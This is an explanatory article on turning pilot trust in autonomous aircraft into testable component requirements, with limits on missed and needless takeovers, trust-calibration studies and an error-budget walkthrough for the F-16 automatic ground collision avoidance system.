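# From pilot trust to component specifications in autonomous aircraft and vehicles

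## What it means to flow a trust requirement down to components

Autonomous aircraft and vehicles carry out some manoeuvres with nobody at the controls, or with a pilot who only watches. Each manoeuvre depends on a chain of parts, such as cameras, software that finds objects in the camera images, a planner that chooses a path, and a flight control system that follows it. Different teams, often in different companies, build these parts to written specifications. Requirements flow-down is the branch of systems engineering that produces those specifications. Engineers start with a system-level requirement, which states what the whole aircraft, including its crew, must achieve in use. They then derive component requirements, which are testable statements of what each part must deliver, chosen so that parts that meet them together satisfy the system-level requirement.

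The system-level statement "the pilot trusts the aircraft to fly this manoeuvre" and the component statement "the detector has 90 per cent recall", meaning that it reports 90 per cent of the objects present, do not imply each other. Suppose that one aircraft in ten in the test images is a glider. A detector that finds every powered aircraft and misses every glider has exactly 90 per cent recall. So does a detector that misses a random tenth of all sightings and usually picks up the same aircraft in the next frame. If its misses are independent, it misses three in a row once in a thousand times. The second detector might be perfectly adequate, but the first cannot detect gliders, and the recall figure does not distinguish between them. The figure also gives the pilot little help in deciding whether to let the aircraft carry on in current conditions, such as haze.

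Somebody therefore has to work out what the trust statement requires of the detector, and organisations do not always arrange for that. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025) observes that teams often develop autonomy independently of the aircraft and then have to certify it retroactively. Its examples are the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which steers an aircraft away from terrain it is about to hit, and Garmin's Autoland.

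### From an expectation to a specification

NASA's systems engineering glossary distinguishes expectations from requirements. An expectation is a need or wish and can be qualitative, while a requirement is a "shall" statement in quantitative terms. "The pilot trusts the aircraft" is therefore still an expectation. The glossary also distinguishes measures of effectiveness from measures of performance. Stakeholders judge the product by a measure of effectiveness, but designers typically cannot use it directly as a target. They can design to a measure of performance, which is a number that helps secure the effectiveness. Each measure of effectiveness generally has two or more measures of performance, so recall could at best be one of several for the pilot's trust.

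In *Development of a Structured Approach for Establishing Mission Engineering Requirements*, Fazzini and Herber (2026) work through the first step for military aircraft whose customer has supplied no requirements. They first define the mission and its context (who, what, when, where and why), then write a success statement in plain words. For close air support, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, the support succeeds if it arrives within the ground commander's decision window, has the intended effects and creates no unacceptable risk to civilians or troops. The window has not yet been defined in minutes, but a judge can already use the statement to pass or fail a mission. Next come supporting definitions, such as that the crew can abort at any point in the attack window, and then engineers turn the words into criteria they can model. A trust requirement can have the same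 kind of success statement: the pilot lets the aircraft finish the manoeuvre when it will succeed, and takes over in time when it will not. Quantifying that statement is a separate measurement problem.

Engineers draw the rest of the sequence as a letter V, whose usual form appears in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025). Down the left side, engineers break the craft into systems, subsystems, assemblies and components, and the requirements flow down with them. At the bottom, teams build the components. Up the right side, they integrate and test them until they have the whole craft.

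Allocation means assigning a share of a higher-level requirement to a particular part. In NASA's usage, the allocated description of a part covers its functions, its interfaces and the verification that will demonstrate them, so the detector team should receive its recall figure together with the test for it. Some requirements are not stated at any higher level. For example, if the designers choose a camera over a radar, the system must cope with a low sun, which pilots did not ask for. The glossary's term for these is derived requirements, and they arise from constraints, the chosen architecture and matters that the higher-level direction only implies.

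Traceability is the recorded link between levels, which the glossary describes as running from a requirement up to its parent and down to its children. The detector team can follow the link upward to see why its 90 per cent figure was set, and challenge it. An engineer who increases the minimum distance from other traffic can follow the link downward to find every component number that needs rework.

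On the way up the V, engineers verify that each part meets its specification and validate that the specification serves the need. The detector that misses gliders passes verification with 90 per cent recall, but validation should catch the flaw. Both activities need realistic conditions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) describes a spacecraft that captures orbital debris using a camera, an arm and a gripper. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, covering matters such as collision avoidance, contact location and grip force, and checked them in simulation and on a physical testbed. The testbed exposed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

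### One manoeuvre through the chain

Suppose an aircraft is flying itself towards an airfield on a hazy afternoon when a glider crosses from the left. The aircraft should turn, pass behind the glider and rejoin its approach while the pilot watches. This involves seven parts.

| Part | What it passes on | What must hold for the hand-over to work |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Images and radar returns with time stamps, to perception | The data are recent, and the glider is large enough in the image to find |
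| Perception | Objects with type, position, speed and a stated uncertainty, to prediction | The list includes the glider, and the uncertainty is about right |
| Prediction | The places each object could reach in the next seconds, to the planner | The glider's true path lies among them as often as stated |
| Planner | A trajectory that turns behind the glider and rejoins, to flight control | The aircraft can fly that turn at its present speed and weight |
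| Flight control | Commands to the control surfaces and engine; the aircraft's actual state, back to the planner | The aircraft stays close enough to the planned path despite gusts |
| Safety monitor | Nothing in ordinary flight; an overriding command when a limit is about to go | Enough time and room remain for the override to work |
| Pilot display | The present action, its reason and the next step, to the pilot | The pilot can take it in and still act |

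Each entry in the last column is also a requirement, and a project can easily leave it without an owner because it concerns two teams. AIAA includes the connections and assumptions between layers, and the ability to trace requirements across layers, among the crucial aspects of an autonomous system.

Real designs have more components than the table shows. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reproduces a typical road-vehicle architecture with eight separate vision components in perception alone. Their outputs go to modules that fuse the data and locate the vehicle on a map. The report also explains why perception must pass on its uncertainty along with its answer. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the vehicle should slow down and move closer, which may resolve the uncertainty. The planner can choose to do this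 only if perception reports that the object is unidentified. If perception passes on only its best guess, the planner will treat the guess as fact. The specification for perception must therefore define the form of the output, which an accuracy figure alone does not do.

Flight control works by feedback. In the basic loop described by Baker and colleagues, a controller compares the desired state with the best estimate of the actual one and issues commands that reduce the difference, while disturbances keep widening it. The whole chain is also a loop, since the turn changes the camera's next image.

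The safety monitor is a type of what AIAA calls run-time assurance, in which a separate function watches an advanced controller and modifies its commands when they would leave predefined bounds. For the display, AIAA distinguishes three levels of awareness that a human needs of an autonomous teammate: what the system is doing, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. The pilot judges the detector only through the display and the way the aircraft flies.

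Farrell and colleagues report a working decomposition of this kind for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable and avoids obstacles. Its engineers broke down the objective using bowtie diagrams, which show a hazard's causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams an argument as claims supported by evidence. They then verified the neural networks that label the sonar images and, separately, aspects of the closed loop.

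### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), from which much later work takes its vocabulary, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust does not always lead to it. A pilot may trust the automation but have no time to engage it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how lay users respond when they learn a model's limitations, follows the human-factors literature in treating trust as a psychological state of the user and trustworthiness as a set of properties of the system, such as competence and reliability.

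Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds trustworthiness overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In their example of overtrust, pilots trusted their autopilot and failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Their review also describes two properties of trust that matter for a single manoeuvre. Trust has good resolution if it changes noticeably when the system's capability changes, and functional specificity if it applies to a particular function or mode. If a pilot trusts "the aircraft" equally in clear air and in haze, that trust has neither property, even if its average level is right.

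*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter condition from the same literature, that trustworthiness must *cause* the trust. If a pilot's trust is at the right level only because a colleague speaks well of the manufacturer, the match is luck, and the trust will not fall when a software update makes the manoeuvre worse.

Engineers also call a component's confidence "calibrated" when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. In an example from the National Academies, if a predictor gives a set of places a pedestrian may be heading for with a probability of 0.99, the true destination must lie in that set 99 per cent of the time. This differs from calibrated trust, which describes the pilot. The detector's probabilities may be exact while a pilot who never sees them trusts the aircraft far too much. Conversely, a pilot who has learned that the traffic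 symbols are unreliable in haze may rely on them less in those conditions, so that the pilot's trust is well calibrated although the detector's confidence is not.

Once these terms are separated, "the pilot can trust the aircraft to fly this manoeuvre" contains two requirements. The first is that the aircraft must be fit to fly the manoeuvre, which flows down to every part from the sensor to the safety monitor. The second is that the pilot's trust must match that fitness, which flows down mostly to the display, the training and how predictably the aircraft behaves. A project needs both. A pilot with calibrated trust in a poor system simply keeps it switched off, and a very good system can end up like the paper-mill controllers if the pilot's trust does not match its fitness.

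### What learned components change

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the processing just before and after it. In the glider example, perception is almost certainly one, and prediction and planning may be. Its specification depends heavily on the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is specified to operate, such as daylight and a minimum visibility. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the whole system and keeps "operational design domain" for the learned component. The distinction is useful because a pilot can work with "visibility above five kilometres", while the detector's team has to restate it as contrast, sun angle and the size of a distant glider in pixels.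 If the restatement leaves something out, the aircraft may legally fly in conditions for which nobody has specified the detector.

The V-model assumes that someone can write down what a part should do. The National Academies report that a learned component's specification is in effect its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. It is also unclear how to state formally that an image contains a car. AIAA warns that it may be impossible to trace requirements in both directions into an AI model, in which case the trace would stop at the component's boundary. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, concludes that a certification framework built on requirement-driven development does not suit data-driven development. To address this problem, EASA extends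 assurance to the data, with controls on how developers collect, select and label them.

The National Academies propose something similar for individual parts. Designers state how much training data a part needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. They plot accuracy against the amount of data, pick a target and read off how much data it requires. The target balances the cost of data, the remaining error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. Information therefore flows up the V as well as down. If the last few points of recall require too much data, the planner may have to keep a wider distance from traffic, and the system engineers then have to reopen an allocation they thought was settled.

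The other difficulty is that learned perception makes mistakes in ordinary operation, even when nothing is broken. Conventional safety analysis works best for parts that fail rarely and in ways an engineer can list, and it can give such parts a failure rate. A learned detector may also miss rare objects such as gliders, because training usually minimises the average error and so gives up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. If the mix of traffic shifts towards those rare cases, as it might near a gliding club, the error rate rises even though the software has not changed.

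Listing the errors in advance is harder still. The National Academies describe a system that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background, a flaw that ordinary test images would not reveal. AIAA describes a related problem with learned controllers. Once trained, the network usually responds the same way to the same input, but a slightly different input may produce a drastically different action. For that reason, AIAA doubts that probability of failure, the usual measure of risk, is always effective for such software.

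The National Academies suggest dividing the operating conditions into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios, then setting and verifying a separate accuracy for each. This would have caught the glider problem if the catalogue had included gliders. But in the same chapter they say that systems in open environments will meet new kinds of object even within their specified conditions, which is hard to reconcile with an exhaustive catalogue. They propose novelty detectors, but concede that nobody can check before deployment whether the novelties used in testing resemble the ones the system will meet. A catalogue can support component requirements for the conditions it lists. For other conditions, designers have to rely on protection elsewhere in the chain, from a more cautious planner, a safety monitor or a pilot who is ready to take over.

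## Writing pilot trust as a requirement that can be tested

A tester can count how often pilots let an aircraft finish the manoeuvres it can complete safely, and how often they take over in time when it cannot. Much of the research on pilots' trust instead measures how much pilots say they trust the automation. The choice of measure affects what every team that works from the requirement has to build.

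### How researchers measure trust

The most common tool is a questionnaire. On a typical one, Schaefer's scale for people who work with robots, respondents rate the system from 0 to 100 on 12 items, such as how dependable, predictable and responsive it was. Pilots fill it in after the flight, so a single score covers both the periods when the automation did well and those when it did badly. To track trust during a mission, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues had operators update a score from 1 to 5 as they worked. In their simulated search-and-rescue mission, the score was related to whether operators followed, checked or rejected the system's recommendations.

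Other measures record what pilots do. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, studied nine pilots in live flight. An autonomous agent flew each pilot's aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored it and managed the mission. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked across to check on it, and their mental workload, then compared these indicators with questionnaires. They did not assess whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low, which they left for later work.

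That question is difficult because each indicator has more than one explanation. A pilot who never disengages the agent may trust it, or may be too busy on the radio to notice that anything is wrong. Long looks at the traffic display may show distrust, or just good practice in haze. Ficke reviews the available measures and finds that none captures trust comprehensively on its own. The US defence department set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust in 2023, and *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes the centre's work on test standards for armament systems. With any measure, a researcher also needs to know how well the automation was performing at the time to judge whether trust was calibrated.

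### What studies with pilots have found

Scielzo and Lin (2025) controlled that performance directly in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. They put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience into an F-16 simulator with four uncrewed wingmen, autonomous aircraft that fly alongside a crewed fighter. Each participant flew four missions against enemy air defences. In each mission the wingmen found five possible targets, some of them decoys, and a tablet in the cockpit showed a confidence score for each. Participants had to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack, but they could check it against each wingman's sensor data. The experimenters made some scores misleading. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right, and they entered the running trust score throughout.

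Trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 in the missions that Scielzo and Lin class as good and 2.37 in those they class as bad. These averages should be treated with caution because their table and text are inconsistent about which recommendations were accurate in two of the four missions. But trust also differed significantly between the other two missions, where the table and text match. One had five accurate recommendations, and the other had three misleading ones followed by two accurate ones.

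They also found that accuracy at the start of a mission anchored trust, and that later changes in accuracy made no significant difference to it. In Lee and See's terms, this trust had low temporal specificity, meaning that it did not follow changes in the automation's capability over time. This is worrying for an aircraft that flies from clear air into haze halfway through an approach, because pilots may not adjust their trust unprompted. The result suggests that designers should make the aircraft announce a loss of capability.

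The evidence that trust improves performance is weaker. The running score had no significant correlation with how accurately participants told targets from decoys, although the paper's discussion claims a relationship. The questionnaire score did correlate with accuracy (0.41) and with compliance, the share of recommendations that participants followed (0.48). But these correlations pool good and bad missions, and accurate recommendations would raise both trust and performance even if trust had no effect on performance. Compliance is also an odd measure of success, since following a misleading recommendation is a mistake.

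*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which fighter pilots' trust in one component affected their trust in the whole system. The researchers call this the pull-down effect. Experienced pilots could still distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones. If the effect also holds inside a single aircraft, a detector that often reports nonexistent traffic could lead pilots to switch off a planner that works well.

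Design can affect how well pilots calibrate their reliance on automation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues gave 24 US Army aviators a computer exercise with four simultaneous tasks, plus automation that could take over work when it estimated that the aviator was overloaded. Each aviator tried four versions, which varied in whether the display showed the automation's state and reasons and whether the automation needed the aviator's agreement to take over. The researchers measured trust by questionnaire, by reliance and by how long the aviators' gaze rested on an automated task. When the automation needed agreement, reliance was better calibrated and aviators spent less time on needless monitoring. Showing the automation's state and reasons did not significantly raise trust, and it increased workload. Although the study did not involve flight,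 its results complicate AIAA's view that a human needs to know the system's reasons as well as its actions.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, January 2026) reported a more favourable result for a different aid. Pilots did other combat tasks during live combat manoeuvres with a simulated autonomous agent in control. The researchers tracked the pilots' gaze and head position, and tested a system designed to help them divide their attention between the agent and those tasks. With the system, task performance and trust rose and workload fell. The changes in performance and workload are useful, but the rise in trust is useful only if the pilots had previously trusted the agent less than it deserved.

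### Two error rates in place of a trust score

As an invented example, suppose a pilot supervises 1,000 manoeuvres like the one with the glider, and 20 of them will end too close to the other aircraft unless the pilot takes over. A pilot who trusts the aircraft completely and never intervenes would get top marks on a trust questionnaire and act correctly in 98 per cent of cases, but would miss all 20 unsafe ones.

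A more watchful pilot takes over in 18 of the 20 unsafe manoeuvres and, needlessly, in 49 of the 980 safe ones. This pilot acts correctly in 949 cases, or 94.9 per cent, which is the lower score despite the 18 dangerous encounters prevented. Counting takeovers does not solve the problem, because a pilot who took over 67 times at random would have the same count but would catch, on average, only one or two of the unsafe manoeuvres.

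The reason is that unsafe manoeuvres are rare. Let p be the share of manoeuvres that are unsafe, N the share of safe ones in which the pilot takes over, and M the share of unsafe ones in which the pilot does not take over in time. The share of correct decisions is then (1 − p)(1 − N) + p(1 − M). With p at 0.02, M can rise from 0 to 1 and lower the total by only two percentage points. A specification should therefore limit N and M separately, for example:

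- **Needless takeovers:** with crossing traffic, in daylight and with visibility above five kilometres, trained pilots shall take over in no more than 5 per cent of the manoeuvres that would have stayed safe.
- **Missed takeovers:** in the same conditions, trained pilots shall fail to take over in time in no more than 10 per cent of the manoeuvres that would have become unsafe.

The watchful pilot just meets both limits. The limits depend on how much harm each error does. In the example, never intervening is the better policy only if a missed takeover is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless one (49 needless takeovers against 18 rescues), and a near-collision is surely worse than that. Needless takeovers still do harm, because a hurried takeover can create a new hazard and pilots who keep interrupting the automation may stop using it.

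A team with a target for a single trust score could also meet it easily by making the display more reassuring. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns about fixed metrics in policy, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Making the display more reassuring would not work with two error rates, because reassured pilots make fewer needless takeovers but miss more of the necessary ones. The team could still improve both rates by choosing easy encounters, so the requirement has to specify the test conditions.

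Missed takeovers are hard to measure in ordinary flying. Even if pilots miss none, testers need 29 unsafe manoeuvres to show with 95 per cent confidence that pilots miss fewer than 10 per cent, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. At 20 unsafe manoeuvres per 1,000, that means flying about 1,450 manoeuvres in total. Testers will usually have to create unsafe encounters in a simulator, but a pilot who has met three of them in an hour will watch far more closely than one on a routine flight. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives a medical example of the same difficulty. AI systems that helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments led to higher costs and no better detection in clinical practice. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

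Testers also have to decide which takeovers were needless, but they can't see how the manoeuvre would have ended if the pilot hadn't taken over. In a simulator, they can rerun the encounter without the pilot, varying the gusts and the other aircraft's path, and class the manoeuvre as unsafe if it breaks the separation limit in more than a stated share of the reruns.

The pilot's judgement cannot replace this. Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed wingman. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) writes that his instinct as a test pilot is to stop a machine that surprises him, although an autonomous agent's surprising action may be correct. For example, if one corner of a patrol area closes, the agent may cut across to cover more ground instead of following the new boundary. In one flight, an agent made a turn that he considered inappropriate,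 and he commanded a pre-planned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision. The takeover may well have been right, but without reruns a tester could not say whether it was needed.

### Whose trust, and for which decision

People other than pilots also have to trust the aircraft. Tate argues that "trust" is too vague for a requirement because it covers the needs of several groups. He proposes asking whose trust is needed, how much confidence their decision requires given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the available evidence justifies in that context. He calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence to authorise its use in specified contexts.

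For the glider manoeuvre, a test-range safety officer who has to approve the first flight mainly needs evidence that the crew can stop the manoeuvre at any point. A regulator who has to approve routine use needs takeover rates from representative pilots and evidence of how often the aircraft gets into unsafe manoeuvres. The pilot has a few seconds to decide whether to intervene, and the only new evidence is what the aircraft is doing and what the display shows. Evidence that persuades one group may mean nothing to another. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that this was irrelevant to regulators but might well have reassured the public.

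The answers can go into an assurance case, which is a structured argument that breaks a claim about the system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The Department of Defense recommends also recording possible "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. One defeater for the claim about missed takeovers is that the simulator pilots were expecting trouble. The department concedes that assurance cases take a lot of work and that it can be hard to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

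Tate's definition of a trustworthy system also affects flow-down. When used correctly, the system must dependably do its job and avoid undesirable behaviour. The people it is meant to work with must also dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that suddenly needs decisive action from a driver after hours of boredom fails the last requirement, however good its software. Under this definition, a high rate of missed takeovers is a system defect, so engineers cannot dismiss it as pilot error and must find out which parts contribute to it.

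### From the pilot's needs to component properties

Johnson's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements* (2016), offers a way to turn trust into design requirements. It concerns a hypothetical uncrewed aircraft that identifies ships on the open ocean while out of radio contact, a job that helicopter crews do now. Johnson breaks the mission into functions such as searching, detecting, tracking and identifying, and separates those that involve reasoning, such as image recognition, from those that do not, such as reading a sensor or a database. For each type, he considers what Lee and See call purpose (what the automation is meant to do), process (how it works) and performance (how well it does it). He then works out what people need to know, perceive or believe about each of these, and writes design requirements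 to match.

The method might apply to the glider detector as follows. Its purpose includes finding certain types of aircraft, so if the developers never trained it on gliders, the pilot must know that. Its process may require several clear frames before it reports an object, so the pilot should learn that haze slows it down. Its performance includes the distance at which it finds a glider in current visibility, which the display could show. Johnson wants engineers to do this analysis before the detailed design, and Tate warns that later changes to training or the user interface generally cannot fix a poor division of work between human and machine. Johnson's aircraft is hypothetical, so the thesis cannot show that its requirements would improve anyone's calibration.

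*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), published by the research organisation MITRE, is a more general source of requirements. It groups findings from the research literature under ten themes, including predictability, directing the human's attention, calibrated trust and the human's ability to redirect the automation. It advises engineers to interview at least three to five experts in every role, then adapt the general requirements to each system. For the glider manoeuvre, the result might include these entries.

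| What the pilot needs | Property that a tester can measure | Component responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable motion | Distance between the path flown and the path shown ten seconds earlier | Planner |
| Timely warning | Time from the warning to the last moment at which a takeover still works | Safety monitor |
| Truthful self-report | Difference between the stated chance of success and the actual success rate | Confidence score |
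| A say in handovers | Share of handovers to the automation that the pilot accepted beforehand | Pilot display and mode logic |
| Control on demand | Delay between the pilot's command and the aircraft's response | Flight control |

The values come from the limits on takeovers. Suppose the glider and the aircraft are closing at 70 metres per second, a pilot needs 8 seconds to notice a warning and take over, and the avoiding turn takes another 12. The warning must then come at least 20 seconds before the aircraft meet, when they are 1,400 metres apart. If perception detects the glider at 2,000 metres, perception and the monitor have about 8.6 seconds to confirm the danger. In haze that cuts the detection range to 1,500 metres, they have about 1.4 seconds. The safety monitor's team is responsible for the warning time but cannot achieve it without a matching requirement on perception's range.

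The needs in the table also conflict. An earlier warning leaves more time but is more often wrong, and false warnings cause needless takeovers. Engineers who specify only the warning time may receive a monitor that gives too many false warnings.

The table includes no requirement that the aircraft explain its reasoning. Tate argues that explanations are useful only when they lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or give stakeholders more confidence in a claim about it. In Vogl and colleagues' experiment, the more informative display mainly increased workload. It seems better to specify the takeover rates and let the display team find out which explanations, if any, improve them.

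### How requirements for behaviour go wrong

Even a table like this can turn into a bad specification. The Department of Defense describes a team of systems engineers specifying that a robot arm avoids objects while it picks up a tool. If they include too much detail, they may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", although the arm cannot do both. Or they may list the objects it must avoid, although no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. If they include too little detail, they may delete all but the top-level statement about autonomy as untestable, and the designer then has no idea what the arm needs to do.

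A trust requirement can fail in the same ways. "The aircraft shall never surprise the pilot" will eventually conflict with "the aircraft shall avoid all traffic", because a glider may appear where only a sudden turn can avoid it. A requirement to warn of every aircraft type listed in an annex doesn't cover gliders if the annex omits them. And if the project keeps only "the pilot shall trust the aircraft", the team building the detector still doesn't know what the detector must do.

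The same action can be right in one situation and wrong in another, so the specification has to cover the available actions and when each is correct. The department adds that written plans for human crews leave out many assumptions because people infer them. A pilot who hears "pass behind the glider" knows not to fly into a cloud to do it, but the planner's team has to write that down. The guidebook also acknowledges that nobody can know every situation in advance. The takeover limits therefore apply only to the conditions that the requirement names, and a regulator can't infer performance at dusk from a good result in daylight.

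### The objection that trust belongs to the pilot

Some will object that none of this specifies trust, because trust is in the pilot's head and depends on training, experience and personality. The Department of Defense partly agrees, treating trust as a personal matter and leaving military leaders to manage individual differences through education and training. Tate goes further and calls it "simply wrong" to think that design choices and testing can build any important kind of trust into a system. The wingman study provides some evidence of such differences. Pilots scored 3.96 out of 5 on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology, and non-pilots scored 3.58. The pilots were also about 17 years older on average, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of flying experience. There is also a gap in training. Search says that no existing guidance teaches operators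 to judge whether an agent that surprises them is smart or broken.

The objection is right about the attitude itself, because no supplier can contract to deliver a pilot's state of mind. But a warning 20 seconds before the aircraft meet, or a planner that keeps to the path it has shown, is an ordinary component requirement that a supplier can satisfy. Without such things, a pilot has little chance of trusting the aircraft appropriately. There is also evidence that design matters with the same people at the controls. In the experiment by Vogl and colleagues, reliance was better calibrated when handovers were voluntary, and stable differences in personality or training cannot explain this because every aviator tried all four versions.

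Training can have its own requirement. Both takeover limits refer to trained pilots, so the project has to define the course, and the organisation that runs it becomes responsible for part of the result, just as the planner's team is. Only tests with pilots can reveal whether they still miss too many takeovers when every component meets its specification. If they do, either the course is inadequate or the engineers have overlooked something that pilots need.

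Because pilots differ, the specification should limit missed takeovers for each pilot as well as for the group. If ten pilots face the same number of unsafe manoeuvres, and nine catch all of them while the tenth catches none, the group misses 10 per cent and passes, much as the detector that missed every glider could pass with 90 per cent recall. Testing the individual limit requires giving each pilot enough unsafe encounters in the simulator to measure their own miss rate.

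## Automatic ground collision avoidance as a worked case of flow-down

When an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over from the pilot, pulls the aircraft clear, and then returns control. Its engineers also had to limit needless and missed takeovers, though here it is the aircraft that takes over. They expressed what pilots would tolerate as a single number of seconds, and the errors of every part have to fit within it.

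*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The unconscious student could not respond to the cockpit warnings of "altitude" and then "pull up", or to the instructor, who radioed three times from another aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

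### Three requirements in order of priority

Without Auto GCAS, the flight would probably have ended in controlled flight into terrain, the Air Force's term for when an aircraft that still responds to its controls hits the ground. The pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or distracted. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), such accidents account for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities. AFRL developed Auto GCAS with NASA and Lockheed Martin.

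Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, give the designers' three requirements in rank order:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The system's purpose, preventing ground collisions, comes last because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and it then protects nobody. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and Niedober and colleagues report that pilots turned these systems off because of needless warnings. A US defence safety council found in 2005–06 that the accident rate had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems. The design paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise ranks preventing a nuisance above recovering the aircraft.

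*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) distinguishes nuisance activations from erroneous ones. The study, for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), considers how to certify Auto GCAS for small civil aircraft. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but the pilot judges the intervention unnecessary, typically because it comes too early. In an erroneous activation, a fault, such as an error in the terrain database, causes the system to intervene, and the manoeuvre may put a safe aircraft in danger. Nuisance activations breach "do not impede", while erroneous ones can also breach "do no harm".

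### Turning pilots' tolerance into seconds

The requirement "do not impede" does not specify anything an engineer can measure. In 1997, the programme ran flight tests to find out how early an automatic recovery could start without pilots objecting. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached their comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

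Pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and timely, starting no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which that manoeuvre would still clear the ground. Since that last moment already depends on how well each aircraft can pull up, the researchers concluded that the 1.5-second limit applies to all aircraft.

The 1.5-second limit also ruled out relying on a warning. Earlier research showed that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, so a useful warning must come at least that long before the last moment, which is earlier than the limit allows. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance warnings, so the aircraft has to recover by itself. In NASA's terms, automatic recovery is a derived requirement. Fighter pilots did not ask for the aircraft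 to take control from them, and Niedober and colleagues expected pilot culture to resist it.

### A pull-up in numbers

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 200 metres per second, wings level, and Auto GCAS pulls up at 5 g. Gravity offsets about 1 g, which leaves about 4 g, or 39 metres per second squared, to curve the path upwards. The radius of the curve is the speed squared divided by this acceleration, or about 1,020 metres. The aircraft therefore loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres, of height before it levels out.

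The aircraft descends 100 metres every second until the pull-up starts. It just misses the ground if the pull-up starts at 137 metres, and crashes if the pull-up starts any lower. The 1.5-second limit allows the pull-up to start up to 150 metres higher, at 287 metres, above which the pilot considers the recovery a nuisance. The designers used the 1.5 seconds as the error budget for the whole system. With invented errors, the budget might look like this.

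| Source | Error | Height | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain map | Ground is 20 m higher than mapped | 20 m | 0.20 s |
| Navigation | Aircraft is 15 m lower than measured | 15 m | 0.15 s |
| Computing and controls | Response takes 0.2 s longer than modelled | 20 m | 0.20 s |
| Trajectory prediction | Aircraft pulls 4.5 g instead of 5 g | 20 m | 0.20 s |
| Total | | 75 m | 0.75 s |

Twenty metres of terrain error and 0.2 seconds of unexpected delay use the same margin, so a project can use a coarser map if it also uses a faster computer. A delay that is always 0.2 seconds uses none of this margin, because the software can send its command 0.2 seconds sooner and the pilot will notice no difference.

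To avoid the ground despite all four errors at once, the system has to start the pull-up 75 metres early, at a measured height of 212 metres. If the errors go the other way, with the ground lower than mapped and the aircraft higher than measured, the recovery starts up to 150 metres earlier than necessary, which uses the whole allowance.

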